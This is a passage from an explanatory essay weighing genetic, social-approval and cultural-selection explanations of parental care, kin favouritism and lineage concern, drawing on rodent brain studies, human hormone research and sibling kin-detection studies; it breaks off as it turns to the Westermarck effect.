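# Why people care about children, lineage and legacy: genes, social reinforcement or cultural selection

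## The question and the three explanations

Most people will look after a helpless infant, do more for relatives than for strangers, hope at some point for children of their own, and care to some degree what becomes of their family after they die. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have long asked where these dispositions come from, and demographers joined them as birth rates fell. One explanation is that the dispositions are innate, a product of natural selection. Another is that each person learns them, because parents, friends and neighbours approve of conduct that serves children and family. A third is that customs favouring descendants spread because the families and communities that kept them lasted, while others dwindled.

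A good explanation of why people care about their descendants must also explain why hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People set up trusts for great-grandchildren, plant slow-growing timber and refuse good offers for family land, all for descendants they will never meet. Yet Morgan (2003) noted in *Is Low Fertility a Twenty-First-Century Demographic Crisis?* that nearly half the world's people in 2000 lived in countries with fertility at or below replacement level, the roughly two children per woman at which a population holds its size. Intentions to have children nevertheless remained widespread. Informal polls by the economist Robin Hanson, reported in *Who Cares About The Future?*, hint at a similar pattern in what people want to promote after their death: deep values ranked second, family eighth and DNA eleventh. The ranking is weak evidence, because people who answer such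 polls are hardly representative of humanity.

### Four dispositions

An explanation that fits one of these dispositions may fail for another, so it helps to distinguish four of them. The first is care for a child who is present, as when a father gets up at three in the morning to feed a crying baby. The second is favouring kin, as when a woman lends her brother money that she would refuse a colleague. The third is wanting children, as when a couple who have none yet save for fertility treatment. The fourth is lineage concern, which means caring whether one's family line, name or works continue, including after one's death. An old farmer whose daughters have moved to the city shows this concern when he asks them never to sell the land.

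People often have some of the four dispositions without the others. A woman who never wanted a child may be devoted to the one she has. The founder of a family firm may worry about whether it will keep the family name, yet barely know his grandchildren. The dispositions also differ in the thinking they require. A baby's cry can move someone who has no idea what a descendant is, but concern for lineage requires the idea of a family that outlasts its members.

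### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours costly help to relatives. His measure, inclusive fitness, is an individual's genetic contribution through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its help to relatives. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping spreads:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene variant as the helper. It is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a grandchild or a niece, and 1/8 for a first cousin.

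Suppose a woman spends years helping her sister and has one child fewer as a result, but her help lets her sister raise three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the one child she forgoes, so selection favours the help. If she does the same for a cousin, rb is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against it. The cousin would have to raise more than eight additional children before selection favoured the help.

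Under the rule, a great-great-grandchild (r = 1/16) counts for less than a niece, because relatedness halves with each generation. But if everyone in a family has two children, the number of descendants doubles each generation, so their combined relatedness stays at 1, from 2 × 1/2 for children to 16 × 1/16 for great-great-grandchildren. An act that benefited all sixteen would count as much as one that gave both children the same benefit each. The rule is therefore compatible with selection for concern about lineage. In practice, though, selection can favour a motive only if it regularly made a difference, and few acts reliably affect people born a century later.

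The rule does not cover how a helper identifies relatives. An animal that helps any nestmate will satisfy it, provided that nestmates are usually siblings. Humans also rely on kin cues, which are signs that lead a person to treat someone as a relative. The anthropologist Zachary Garfield, in *Legacy and constraint in the evolution of human culture*, lists living together, facial resemblance and smell. He adds that such cues are ambiguous beyond close kin and open to error and cultural reinterpretation.

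### Why selection favoured a trait, and what moves a person

People like sweet things, presumably, because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more descendants. But a child who reaches for a biscuit wants something sweet and isn't thinking about descendants. The evolutionary explanation for why parents care for their offspring can likewise differ from the parents' own motives. Biologists often describe this difference as one between "proximate" and "ultimate" causes, but Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because biologists use it for both a trait's history and its adaptive function.

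The biologist Richard Alexander (1990), in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, describes how far people's conscious goals can be from reproduction. A person may pursue status, which tends to go with power, which tends to go with wealth, which tends to go with the means of raising children. That person may never think about reproduction, and may vehemently deny that it is a goal. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a human engineer who has built a creature able to reason about consequences. The engineer would simply have given it the aim of inclusive fitness, and it would have had no use for condoms. Humans instead evolved a liking for fatty food and sex, without that aim.

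Evidence about fitness does less to distinguish the three explanations than it seems to. If parents who cared for their children left more grandchildren, that would be consistent with all three, because they differ on what made the parents care.

AI alignment researchers study how to give artificial systems the aims their designers intend. They took up this question because humans are their main example of learners whose values came from an outer selection process. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), asked whether people who care deeply about their children care that the children have genomes. What this implies for machines is still disputed.

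### Rewards, incentives and norms

To compare the explanations, we need to distinguish what a person wants for itself from what they want as a means. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, do this with two functions from the mathematics of decision-making. The transition function represents a person's beliefs about which action leads to which outcome, and it changes when, for example, they learn a quicker road to the market. The reward function assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is in its own right, and it changes when the person comes to care about something new.

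An innate reward is an outcome that people find rewarding without having learned to. Food, water and sexual partners are the standard examples, and Rigoli and Lennon add outcomes tied to social motives and to curiosity. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on learning from social reward, treats play, the warm glow of generosity and pride in work done when nobody is watching as rewards that selection probably shaped. The most important proposal here comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who posits in *Social drives 1* an innate "approval reward" that makes people want their friends and idols to like them, be impressed by them and give them credit.

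An acquired incentive is an outcome that a person was once neutral about but has learned to want for itself. For example, a young man might want a son while living in a village where people respect fathers and pity bachelors. If he moves to a city where nobody cares whether he has a son and the wish fades, he wanted a son as a means to respect. If the wish persists, having a son may be an acquired incentive. But an innate wish would also persist, so we would also need to know that he didn't have the wish before village life influenced him.

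Norms are patterns of behaviour that people maintain through approval, disapproval or punishment. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, the behavioural scientists Daniel Nettle and Christophe Heintz consider it a distinctive feature of human culture that someone who departs from a custom is disapproved of as well as unusual. Garfield reports that in many pastoralist communities, elders control who may marry whom, and a young person who defies them risks losing the chance to have children.

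Cultural selection is the process by which some norms become common because the families or groups that hold them persist, or because others copy them. It does not require genetic differences. Suppose that a tenth of couples have a norm of raising three children and the rest a norm of raising two, and that all children keep their parents' norm and marry someone who shares it. The ratio of three-child to two-child couples grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, and after ten generations more than 85 per cent of couples hold the three-child norm. If a third of the children from three-child families instead adopt the two-child norm, only two children per couple keep the three-child norm. The number of three-child couples then stays constant while the number of two-child couples grows, so the three-child norm becomes less common despite its higher fertility. Vertical transmission, the passing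 of a norm from parents to children, therefore matters as much as the number of children. Copying from neighbours or prestigious strangers can also make a norm more or less common.

### The three accounts and the combined account

According to the direct genetic account, natural selection produced motives or rewards specific to offspring and kin. A parent's tenderness towards a baby is like the taste for sugar in that it needs the right trigger and perhaps some practice, but not other people's approval. This account is narrower than the claim that genes matter. In *Why Have Children in the 21st Century?*, Morgan and King (2001) examine the argument that evolution predisposed people to childbearing by making sex and parenthood pleasurable. Of these two pleasures, only pleasure in parenthood is specific to offspring. Before reliable contraception, pleasure in sex would have produced children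 whether or not anybody wanted them, so selection may have done little to strengthen the desire for children itself.

The social reinforcement account holds that people come to value descendants because others approve of behaviour that benefits descendants. Simon Beard, a moral philosopher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *When are you going to have children?*, observes that social and ethical values have always strongly influenced the decision to have children, even if people consider it private. Parents exert this influence, for example, when they keep asking a newly married couple about grandchildren.

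On the cultural selection account, norms favouring descendants spread because the families or groups that held them persisted or because others copied them. The account addresses why so many communities approve of having heirs and so few approve of having none, which social reinforcement leaves open. Following earlier work on cultural evolution, Rigoli and Lennon describe the simplest form of this process, in which some elements of culture die out because they make people less likely to have heirs, while others spread because they make people more likely to have them.

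The combined account, the view under test, joins the last two explanations and adds an innate foundation. General rewards such as approval teach each person to value lineage, and selection among norms determined what people approve of. As a boy, the old farmer heard neighbours praise an uncle who had turned down a good price for his fields, and noticed that they fell silent around a cousin who had sold. He liked approval, as children do. By the age of seventy he wants the land to stay in the family, and would want it even if every neighbour had gone. The neighbours praised the uncle because families that sold their land had moved away, so those who remained were largely the children of families that had kept theirs. This account doesn't require a gene for caring about land, surnames or great-grandchildren.

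Morgan and King earlier compared biological predisposition, social coercion and rational choice as explanations for having children in countries where children cost their parents far more than they bring in. The comparison below has no column for rational choice because a theory of choice explains how people weigh the things they value, but not how they came to value children.

The three explanations are partly compatible. Nettle and Heintz reject the assumption that the more culture explains, the less evolution can. They argue that varied traditions require an evolved psychology that makes them possible. For example, people can learn from approval only if they care about it. Research on pride illustrates how the explanations may fit together. In an article by Andrea Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer describes pride as an internal reward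 that evolved to draw people towards acts that make others value them. Evolution would then supply the reward, local culture would determine which acts earn it, and people would learn to connect the two. Alexander argues that selection also shaped how people learn, so they may learn some things, such as who their relatives are, more readily than others.

The three explanations are compatible, but there is still disagreement about how specific the reward that evolution supplied is. It might be tied to a particular infant or sibling, or it might be as general as a liking for praise. It may also be specific for the care of a newborn and general for concern about lineage.

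### What each account predicts

| Observation | Direct genetic | Social reinforcement | Cultural selection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universality across cultures | Present in all societies, in much the same form | Present where people approve of it, weak where they do not | Common in groups that have lasted, in forms that vary with their history | Liking for approval everywhere; lineage concern common but variable in form |
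| Response to kin cues | Strong, even when the cues conflict with what people are told | Slight, once one allows for whom the community treats as kin | Follows the group's kinship rules, which may include adopted heirs and leave out daughters' children | Follows the rules; any further effect of cues points to a specific inherited motive |
| Speed of change when approval changes | Little change within a lifetime | Years, among people who notice the change | Generations, or faster where people copy outsiders | Fast among the young, slow among adults who already hold the value |
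| Attachment to non-relatives | Arises where cues mislead or an alliance pays | As strong as attachment to relatives, given equal approval | Strong where outsiders can carry on the family or the group | Strong where norms count the outsider as family |
| Conduct that lowers genetic fitness | A by-product of new conditions, such as contraception | Common wherever it earns approval | Lasts only if recruits or benefits to the group make up for lost heirs | People do it for approval; the norm behind it still needs recruits or group benefits |

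Some rows distinguish between the explanations better than others. The universality of infant care is a poor test on its own, because cultural selection also predicts it. Every society has helpless infants, and a community whose norms allowed general neglect of them would not have lasted. Variation in parental behaviour is also weak evidence against evolved motives. Brown, Dickins and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary accounts of human behavioural diversity*, point out that parental behaviour varies widely within and between populations, and a flexible evolved mechanism would produce some of that variation by responding to local conditions.

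Attachment to non-relatives is also hard to interpret. Garfield describes godparenthood in parts of Latin America, where the tie can rival one of blood, and milk kinship in various Islamic societies, where breastfeeding another woman's child creates a bar to marriage and duties equal to those between blood relatives. These ties seem to show norms overriding genes, but Garfield allows that they may still raise inclusive fitness by bringing allies and a good reputation. The rows on kin cues and speed of change separate the explanations better, because the explanations make different predictions about what a person will feel when the cues or the approval change but the genes stay the same.

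The direct genetic account would be less plausible if adults showed no special response to infants until they were taught to, or if kin cues had no effect among people with the same official relationship. A steep fall within one generation in the number of children people say they want would also be hard for this account to explain, since genes cannot change that fast. A defender could reply that the motive had stayed constant while raising children became harder, so a fall in stated wishes counts against the account only among people whose circumstances have not worsened.

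Evidence that people care just as strongly about children, lineage and legacy when their community is indifferent or hostile to these concerns would count against social reinforcement. The lack of an audience may not. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes claims that approval reward operates even in solitude, whenever people think or do things their friends and idols would approve of. If he is right, social reinforcement could explain concern for lineage even though no one can enjoy approval after death, and the useful test is whether the concern changes when those friends and idols change their minds.

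The cultural selection account requires evidence that families and groups with certain norms outlasted others. It fails for a given norm if the families and groups that held it lasted no longer than others and nobody copied it from them. The family version of the account also fails if children adopt norms from their peers as readily as from their parents. A norm that spreads through television within a decade is cultural, but it spreads too quickly for the survival of families to have played a part.

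The combined account makes definite predictions, although it risks explaining any result because it has innate, learned and historical parts. Lineage concern should be rare in people who grew up without anyone approving of it. Where norms are equal, closer genetic relatedness should add little to it. When approval changes, lineage concern should change first in the young and later in their elders. Rigoli and Lennon would expect this lag anyway, because people keep imitating a majority whose wants have not yet changed. If people in many unconnected societies wanted genetic descendants above all others, despite the disapproval of everyone around them, the combined account would be wrong about lineage and the direct genetic account would be right.

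## Caring for a newborn: what is built in and what experience adds

Rodents provide the strongest evidence for the direct genetic account, because they are unlikely to think about lineage and can be studied in experiments that could not be done on people. Researchers can destroy one type of brain cell in a female mouse, delete her receptor for a single hormone, or keep her away from newborns until adulthood, and then see whether she looks after a pup.

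A rodent mother carries stray pups back to the nest in her mouth, licks them, crouches over them to nurse and repairs the nest. Virgin male mice, by contrast, typically attack pups. Virgin female mice often tend pups or ignore them, but virgin female rats kill newborns, according to *Maintenance and Decline of the Suppression of Infanticide in Mother Rats* (Peters, Sist and Kristal, 1991). This tendency disappears shortly before a rat gives birth and does not return for at least the first two weeks of nursing. An explanation of parental care has to account for this change as well as the care itself.

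### The neurons behind parental care

The medial preoptic area is a small part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and mating. Damage to it stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although the animals still move and perceive more or less normally. Researchers have since found the same in mice, sheep and marmosets, according to the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026). The marmoset result is the most relevant to people because marmosets are primates.

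Damage to a whole brain region affects many kinds of cell. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) focused on neurons that produce galanin, a small signalling molecule. Some of these neurons became active when male or female mice cared for pups, and a different set became active during mating. The team then destroyed the galanin neurons genetically. Mice that had mated, and would normally have cared for pups, became largely indifferent to them, while virgin females became as likely to kill pups as virgin males, according to Harvard Magazine's *Locating the ‘Command Neurons That Drive Parental Behavior’* (2015). Stimulating the neurons suppressed aggression in males and made both sexes groom pups.

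Wu and colleagues also studied virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals at close range. These males looked after pups instead of attacking them. So virgin male mice already have what they need to care for pups, but chemical signals from the pups normally keep them from doing so.

Catherine Dulac, who led the work, suggested to Harvard Magazine that a second, then unidentified group of neurons drives infanticide and that the two groups inhibit each other. Jamieson and Kohl describe later experiments that found a good candidate in a neighbouring structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. Activating its neurons promotes attacks on pups and suppresses the neurons that promote care, while activating the care neurons has the opposite effect. An animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between the two groups.

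Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, sorted the galanin neurons by the brain areas they connect to and found groups tuned to separate aspects of parenting, such as movement and motivation. One set of connections responds to live pups and their smell, but not to recorded pup calls or pup-like objects, which looks like a system specific to infants. But some neurons involved in parenting are also active when a mouse helps another adult, and Jamieson and Kohl consider it unsettled whether parental care has a dedicated circuit or uses part of a more general social one.

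### How pregnancy prepares a mother

Hormones change these neurons before the pups are born. Progesterone and oestradiol, the main form of oestrogen, rise steeply during pregnancy, and by late pregnancy a female mouse given pups looks after them as well as a mother does. According to Jamieson and Kohl, oestradiol lowers the galanin neurons' background firing but makes them easier to excite, while progesterone gives them more connections through which other neurons can activate them. As a result, the neurons fire less overall but respond more strongly and selectively to pups. If researchers delete the receptor for either hormone in these neurons alone, pregnancy no longer improves the mouse's care.

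Prolactin, the hormone that maintains milk production, acts on the same region, the medial preoptic area. Mice without prolactin receptors there fail to care for their pups but still produce milk, so removing the receptors comes close to removing only the motive to care. Oxytocin, which drives labour and the release of milk, seems to matter most when care begins. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slow to start nurturing, but their care is close to normal once they start.

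### Working for pups

A mother rat will also learn an arbitrary task to get a pup. Viemeister, Pierce and Tyler (1964), in *Bar Press Behavior Reinforced by Pup Retrieval*, built an alley a yard long with a nest at one end. Pressing a bar beside the nest turned on a light and opened a door, so the mother could fetch a pup from the far end. The experimenters removed the pups from the nest so that she never ran out of pups to fetch. In a session before the bar gave her access to pups, one rat pressed it three times. After training, she pressed it 780 times in a session of the same length and earned a pup 99 times.

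This rat was the best performer in an exploratory study. Other rats pressed little or not at all, but they had hardly retrieved pups to begin with. Some trained females kept pressing after they had stopped retrieving. They ran to the pup, examined it and left it where it was.

Lee (1999), in *Mother rats bar-press for pups*, used a similar method to separate the wish for a pup from the ability to look after one. The rats first learned to press a bar for Froot Loops. After they gave birth, each press sent a pup down a chute instead. Damage to either the medial preoptic area or the lateral amygdala reduced pressing for pups. Damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, impaired the care that mothers gave their pups in the home cage but did not reduce pressing for pups.

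Pups appeal strongly to mother rats, but only for a time. The rats sometimes press a lever more for pups than for cocaine. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat’s maternal behavior?*, a review of rat mothering, reports that in the first week after giving birth they also prefer a chamber they associate with pups to one they associate with cocaine. In an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman, described in *Wired for motherhood*, nursing mice pressed a lever for pups far more often than virgin mice did.

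According to the leading model, activity in the medial preoptic area stimulates the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and this dopamine makes pups attractive. Dopamine also seems to help the animal learn. In virgin mice that had begun to spend time with pups, the dopamine neurons were most active during contact, and this response shrank as the mice got better at retrieving pups. When researchers silenced the neurons during contact, the mice were worse at retrieving afterwards. But Lee's rats kept pressing for pups after damage to the nucleus accumbens, so the model probably leaves out at least one other route. Jamieson and Kohl regard it as an open question how an infant's signals become attractive.

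The mother rats learned to press a bar with pups as the reward, just as they would have learned to press it for food. On the direct genetic account, they had to learn to press the bar but did not have to learn to find pups rewarding.

### What experience adds

Experience can also produce parental care in animals that have never been pregnant. In *Nonhormonal Basis of Maternal Behavior in the Rat*, Rosenblatt (1967) kept virgin rats with young pups day after day. Within about a week, the rats typically began to retrieve the pups, lick them and crouch over them as if to nurse. So did females without ovaries or without a pituitary gland, and so did males. Maternal behaviour therefore does not require hormones, although they speed it up.

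Biologists call this process sensitisation, and its effects can last for weeks or months. In mice, repeated contact with pups increases activity in the medial preoptic area and weakens pathways that make pups aversive. Hunger can make a virgin mouse neglect or attack pups, but Jamieson and Kohl report that it does not have this effect on a virgin already used to them.

Sensitisation is a kind of learning, but it gives little support to the social reinforcement account, because contact with pups is enough to make a rat care for them without social approval. Some care appears without even this much experience. In preliminary work that Jamieson and Kohl describe, young mice abruptly began to look after pups between their fourteenth and fifteenth days of life, whatever their earlier social experience.

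Living with a mother can lead virgin female mice to start caring for pups sooner. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, housed 14 virgins with a mother and her litter and another 10 with pups but no mother. Those living with a mother began to retrieve pups (carry them back to the nest) reliably on the second day, earlier than the others, though "reliably" meant only more than one success in ten trials. Days of continuous video showed mothers herding virgins back into the nest hundreds of times. The more a virgin was herded on the first day, the more likely she was to retrieve pups by the end of that day (r = 0.75).

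Herding brings a virgin into contact with pups, so the team also tested whether watching alone was enough. Over four days, virgins who did not live with the mother were present while she retrieved pups 40 times. About half an hour after each day's demonstrations, the team tested whether the virgins would retrieve pups themselves.

| What stood between the virgin and the mother | Virgins that learned to retrieve |
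|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 15 |
| A transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| An opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| A transparent barrier, in virgins without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

The large difference between the transparent and opaque barriers shows that sight matters. The evidence for oxytocin in the last row is weaker, because groups this small could differ that much by chance. Carcea and colleagues strengthened it with a further experiment, in which they blocked oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex, where mice process pup calls. Of the virgins treated this way, 2 of 10 learned to retrieve pups, compared with 7 of 9 given salt water.

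It is less clear what the virgins learned. They may have copied the mother's action, or the sight of another mouse may have roused them and activated a system they already had. Jamieson and Kohl mention a preprint that supports the second explanation: virgin mice became more parental after watching videos of adult mice that weren't caring for pups. Neither explanation requires the virgins to want the mother's approval.

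### Human mothers and fathers

No one can repeat these experiments on people, so most of the human evidence is correlational. Brain scans show that infants' faces and cries activate reward regions in mothers, often more strongly when the infant is their own. This response tends to correlate with measures of attachment. The timing of hormonal changes in late pregnancy predicts how sensitively a mother later responds to her baby. Neither finding establishes that the brain response or the hormones caused the attachment.

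Studies that follow the same men over time give better evidence of whether fatherhood lowers testosterone. Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, followed 624 young men in the Philippines for four and a half years. Among those who found a partner and became fathers, morning testosterone fell by a median of 26 per cent and evening testosterone by 34 per cent. Among those who stayed single and childless, the falls were 12 and 14 per cent. Men with higher testosterone at the start were more likely to become fathers, so low testosterone beforehand does not explain the fathers' larger decline. Living with a partner and a baby probably lowers testosterone, perhaps partly through lost sleep or less interest in seeking new partners. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare also had lower testosterone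 than those who did none, but this may be because men with lower testosterone take on more childcare.

In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014) scanned 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of themselves with their own babies. Twenty were mothers who did most of the care, 21 were fathers who played a secondary role, and 48 were gay fathers raising a baby without a mother. The amygdala, which is involved in emotion and vigilance, responded about as strongly in the gay fathers as in the mothers, and less strongly in the fathers in a secondary role. The gay fathers also had high activity in a region used for interpreting other people's behaviour.

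These men had never been pregnant, so pregnancy can't be necessary for the response. Fathers who spent more time on childcare had stronger links between the two regions, which suggests that looking after a baby changes the brain, as it does in a sensitised rat. But the researchers did not scan anyone before the baby arrived, and men who go to great lengths to have a child may differ from other fathers from the outset.

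Pregnancy itself also affects the brain. Servin-Barthet and colleagues (2025), in *Pregnancy entails a U-shaped trajectory in human brain structure linked to hormones and maternal attachment*, scanned women before, during and after pregnancy. Grey matter volume fell until late pregnancy and partly recovered after the birth. Mothers who had not carried their child showed no such dip, which suggests that pregnancy caused it, rather than the arrival of a baby. The dip also tracked changes in oestrogen. Its effect on a mother's care is less certain, because the link to attachment is again a correlation and depended partly on her mental health.

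The adults in these studies probably all grew up among people who approve of fondness for babies. Even women without children find plump, healthy-looking infants rewarding to look at, but a lifetime of that approval could have contributed to this. The best reason to think that people inherit some of this response is that rats, sheep and marmosets share a system for caring for young, and it would be odd if humans alone had lost it and learned the same behaviour instead.

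An inherited disposition may still depend heavily on circumstances. Great ape mothers have carried dead infants for days, but human mothers in traditional societies sometimes abandon a newborn they consider defective, and they adjust how much they invest according to the help available, as Hrdy and Burkart (2020) note in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*. This is compatible with the direct genetic account, since whether a rodent cares for a pup or attacks it also depends on hunger, stress and reproductive state.

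### What infants learned from having several carers

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy considers what infants had to do to be looked after, rather than what adults feel about them. Human children take many years to feed themselves, yet human mothers have their babies closer together than other apes do. A foraging mother could hardly have fed several dependent children alone, so Hrdy infers that others must have helped. She argues that a mother's commitment came to depend on this help, so a baby could no longer count on care even from its own mother.

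A young chimpanzee clings to its mother and has little need to attract attention, but an early human baby passed from one adult to another had to attract and hold theirs. When a smile or a babble brought food or a cuddle, the baby was more likely to repeat it. Hrdy and Burkart argue that infants thus learned within their own lifetimes to watch what other people wanted and eventually to adopt some of those preferences. The infants who did this best were more likely to survive, so over many generations selection favoured children who were eager to please from the start.

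Marmosets allow a partial test because they and their close relatives, the tamarins, are the only primates besides humans whose helpers provide much of the young's food. In one experiment, researchers separated pairs of marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during the twins' first two months. One twin consistently heard recorded parental calls in reply to its own, while the other heard them less consistently. The twin that received more consistent replies developed adult-like calls faster. Human babies begin to babble at five to seven months, which in foraging societies is often when people other than the mother start giving them chewed food. These parallels support the claim that attention from carers shapes how infants communicate. They provide much less evidence about whether it also shapes what infants value.

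Marmosets also show that shared care alone isn't enough to produce concern for reputation. They share food generously and readily help one another, but they don't help more when others are watching. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that marmosets cannot picture how they appear to others, and that concern for reputation arose in humans because shared care developed in an ape that already had some grasp of what others think. That is plausible, but if they are right, this combination has occurred only once, and nobody can observe how it unfolded. They themselves call their reconstruction "inevitably speculative".

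Researchers also disagree about who helped. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes disputes the older view that fathers hunted to feed their families. In *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023), she cites evidence that men among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, seldom bring down large game. In a small early sample of Hadza families, mothers fed their weaned children themselves until a new baby came, and then grandmothers took over. But Hawkes accepts Hrdy's central point that infants who depended on food from others had to compete for it by forming relationships.

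If Hrdy is right, selection gave children a general interest in pleasing the people around them, and those people's preferences determined what the children came to value. The combined account requires this kind of inherited interest. Hrdy's argument does not establish whether carers approved of anything to do with descendants.

### From a baby in the room to a child not yet conceived

Even if people inherit a disposition to care for babies, the rodent evidence doesn't support the conclusion that they also inherit a wish to have them. The system that produces care responds to smells, calls and touch, and a mother rat's care falters when she loses two or more of the relevant senses. A child who doesn't exist yet provides none of these signals. Virgin mice with no experience of pups at first ignore even their distress calls, which would be unexpected if the mice already wanted pups.

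Progesterone makes a pregnant mouse build a nest before her pups are born. This nest-building begins only after conception, so it could help explain why expectant parents prepare a room for the baby, but not why they wanted a child.

People, unlike mice, can imagine a baby. A woman who has enjoyed looking after her sister's son may expect to enjoy having a child of her own, so an inherited response to infants could contribute to her wish for one. If people often come to want children this way, the wish should grow with time spent around babies, and adopting a newborn should satisfy it about as well as giving birth. Researchers could test this by following childless adults before and after they spend several months helping with a relative's baby, and comparing them with similar adults who do not. Even a positive result would not explain, for example, why some couples insist on a son or want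 a child who is genetically theirs.

Maternal care depends little on genetic relatedness itself. Lee's rats worked to obtain foster pups, and female mice readily retrieve other females' pups. Ewes are choosier because they learn their own lamb's smell in the first hours after birth, but they too rely on a cue to kinship rather than detecting shared genes directly.

Concern for lineage is even further from anything in these experiments. Grandmothers come closest, since they improve the survival of their grandchildren in humans and of their grandcalves in killer whales and Asian elephants. Hrdy and Burkart report that a few hours of close contact with a baby can raise grandparents' oxytocin, but this requires the grandchild to be present. A rat's interest in retrieving pups fades at about the time the pups' eyes open and they can move around on their own. Someone who worries about who will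 own the family farm in a hundred years is thinking of people they will never see or hear.

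## Siblings, stepchildren and adopted children: how people decide who counts as kin

Nobody can perceive shared genes, so a gene that inclines people to help relatives can work only through cues that usually accompanied relatedness in the past. People have a harder task than a ewe identifying her newborn lamb, because they also have siblings, nieces and cousins to identify. Growing up in the same home is one such cue. When unrelated children are raised together, researchers can see whether people respond to the cue or to relatedness itself.

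Physical likeness is one possible cue to kinship. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) reports that some rodents treat relatives differently from non-relatives even if they grew up apart. It also reports that people can recognise kin from physical cues more often than chance, and that they behave more kindly towards those they take to be kin. But a cue can be better than chance and still be too unreliable for deciding who deserves a large sacrifice.

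*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) argues that children cannot learn which signs indicate kinship where they live, because they could find out which signs predict relatedness only if they already knew who their relatives were. It concludes that people must inherit a few basic cues. But this argument leaves out language. Adults tell children who their brothers and cousins are and praise them for being kind to these relatives, so a child who likes approval could come to favour kin without any inherited cue. The most useful cases for testing these explanations are therefore those where a kinship cue conflicts with what people believe or have been told.

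### Two cues to a brother or sister

An older child can watch its mother nurse a newborn, which among our ancestors was excellent evidence that the baby was a sibling. The younger child was not yet born when its mother nursed the older one, so it needs another cue. Lieberman and colleagues propose that this cue is the number of years the two children live together under their parents' care.

On their theory, the mind combines both cues into one estimate of how closely related each familiar person is. This estimate influences both willingness to help that person and disgust at the thought of sex with them. Selection would have favored linking sexual disgust to relatedness because the children of close relatives are more likely to suffer from harmful genes. If one estimate governs both responses, they should vary with the same cues.

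Over 600 people took part, most in their late teens or early twenties. Of these, 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. A third group ranked 19 wrongs that ranged from speeding to child molestation and included sex and marriage between a brother and sister.

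The table shows how strongly each response correlated with years of shared residence before the age of 18.

| Response | Did not see mother care for the newborn sibling | Saw mother care for the newborn sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |

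The number of years people had lived with a sibling affected how helpful they were only if they lacked the newborn cue. These people needed roughly 14 to 18 years of shared residence to become as helpful as those with the cue. This fits poorly with the social reinforcement account. If parents' praise made children generous to their siblings, an older child with ten years of such praise should be more generous than one with three.

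Years spent living with a sibling did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general. This counts against the possibility that happy, stable families keep siblings together longer and also make them kinder. Moral opposition to incest also increased with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. This result is less secure, because *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports that among women, years with a sister affected disgust and moral judgement but years with a brother did not.

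The researchers also had no direct evidence of what participants had seen as children. They counted the newborn cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. The measure therefore relies partly on participants' beliefs, but it predicted help for younger siblings better than either component alone.

Lieberman and colleagues also compared the cues with people's beliefs by looking at participants who knew that their older step- or adoptive sibling was unrelated to them. Those who had lived with the sibling for longer still tended to help them more (a correlation of 0.38). Among men, more years together also went with more disgust at the idea of sex with the sibling (0.47). These are the most relevant figures in the study, but they come from only 22 and 16 sibling pairs, respectively.

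Among younger siblings as a whole, years together predicted sexual aversion better than beliefs about relatedness did, but beliefs were the better predictor of help. The correlation between years together and help fell to 0.12 once the researchers controlled for beliefs, while the correlation between beliefs and help was still 0.29 after they controlled for years together. Help therefore seems to depend partly on whom people believe to be their kin. But beliefs about siblings are nearly always correct, so this result could also reflect some physical cue to actual relatedness. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* nevertheless concludes that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does.

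### When unrelated children grow up together

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. Ordinary families are a poor test of this Westermarck effect, because siblings share both a home and genes and also learn that incest is wrong. Researchers have instead studied customs under which unrelated children grew up together.

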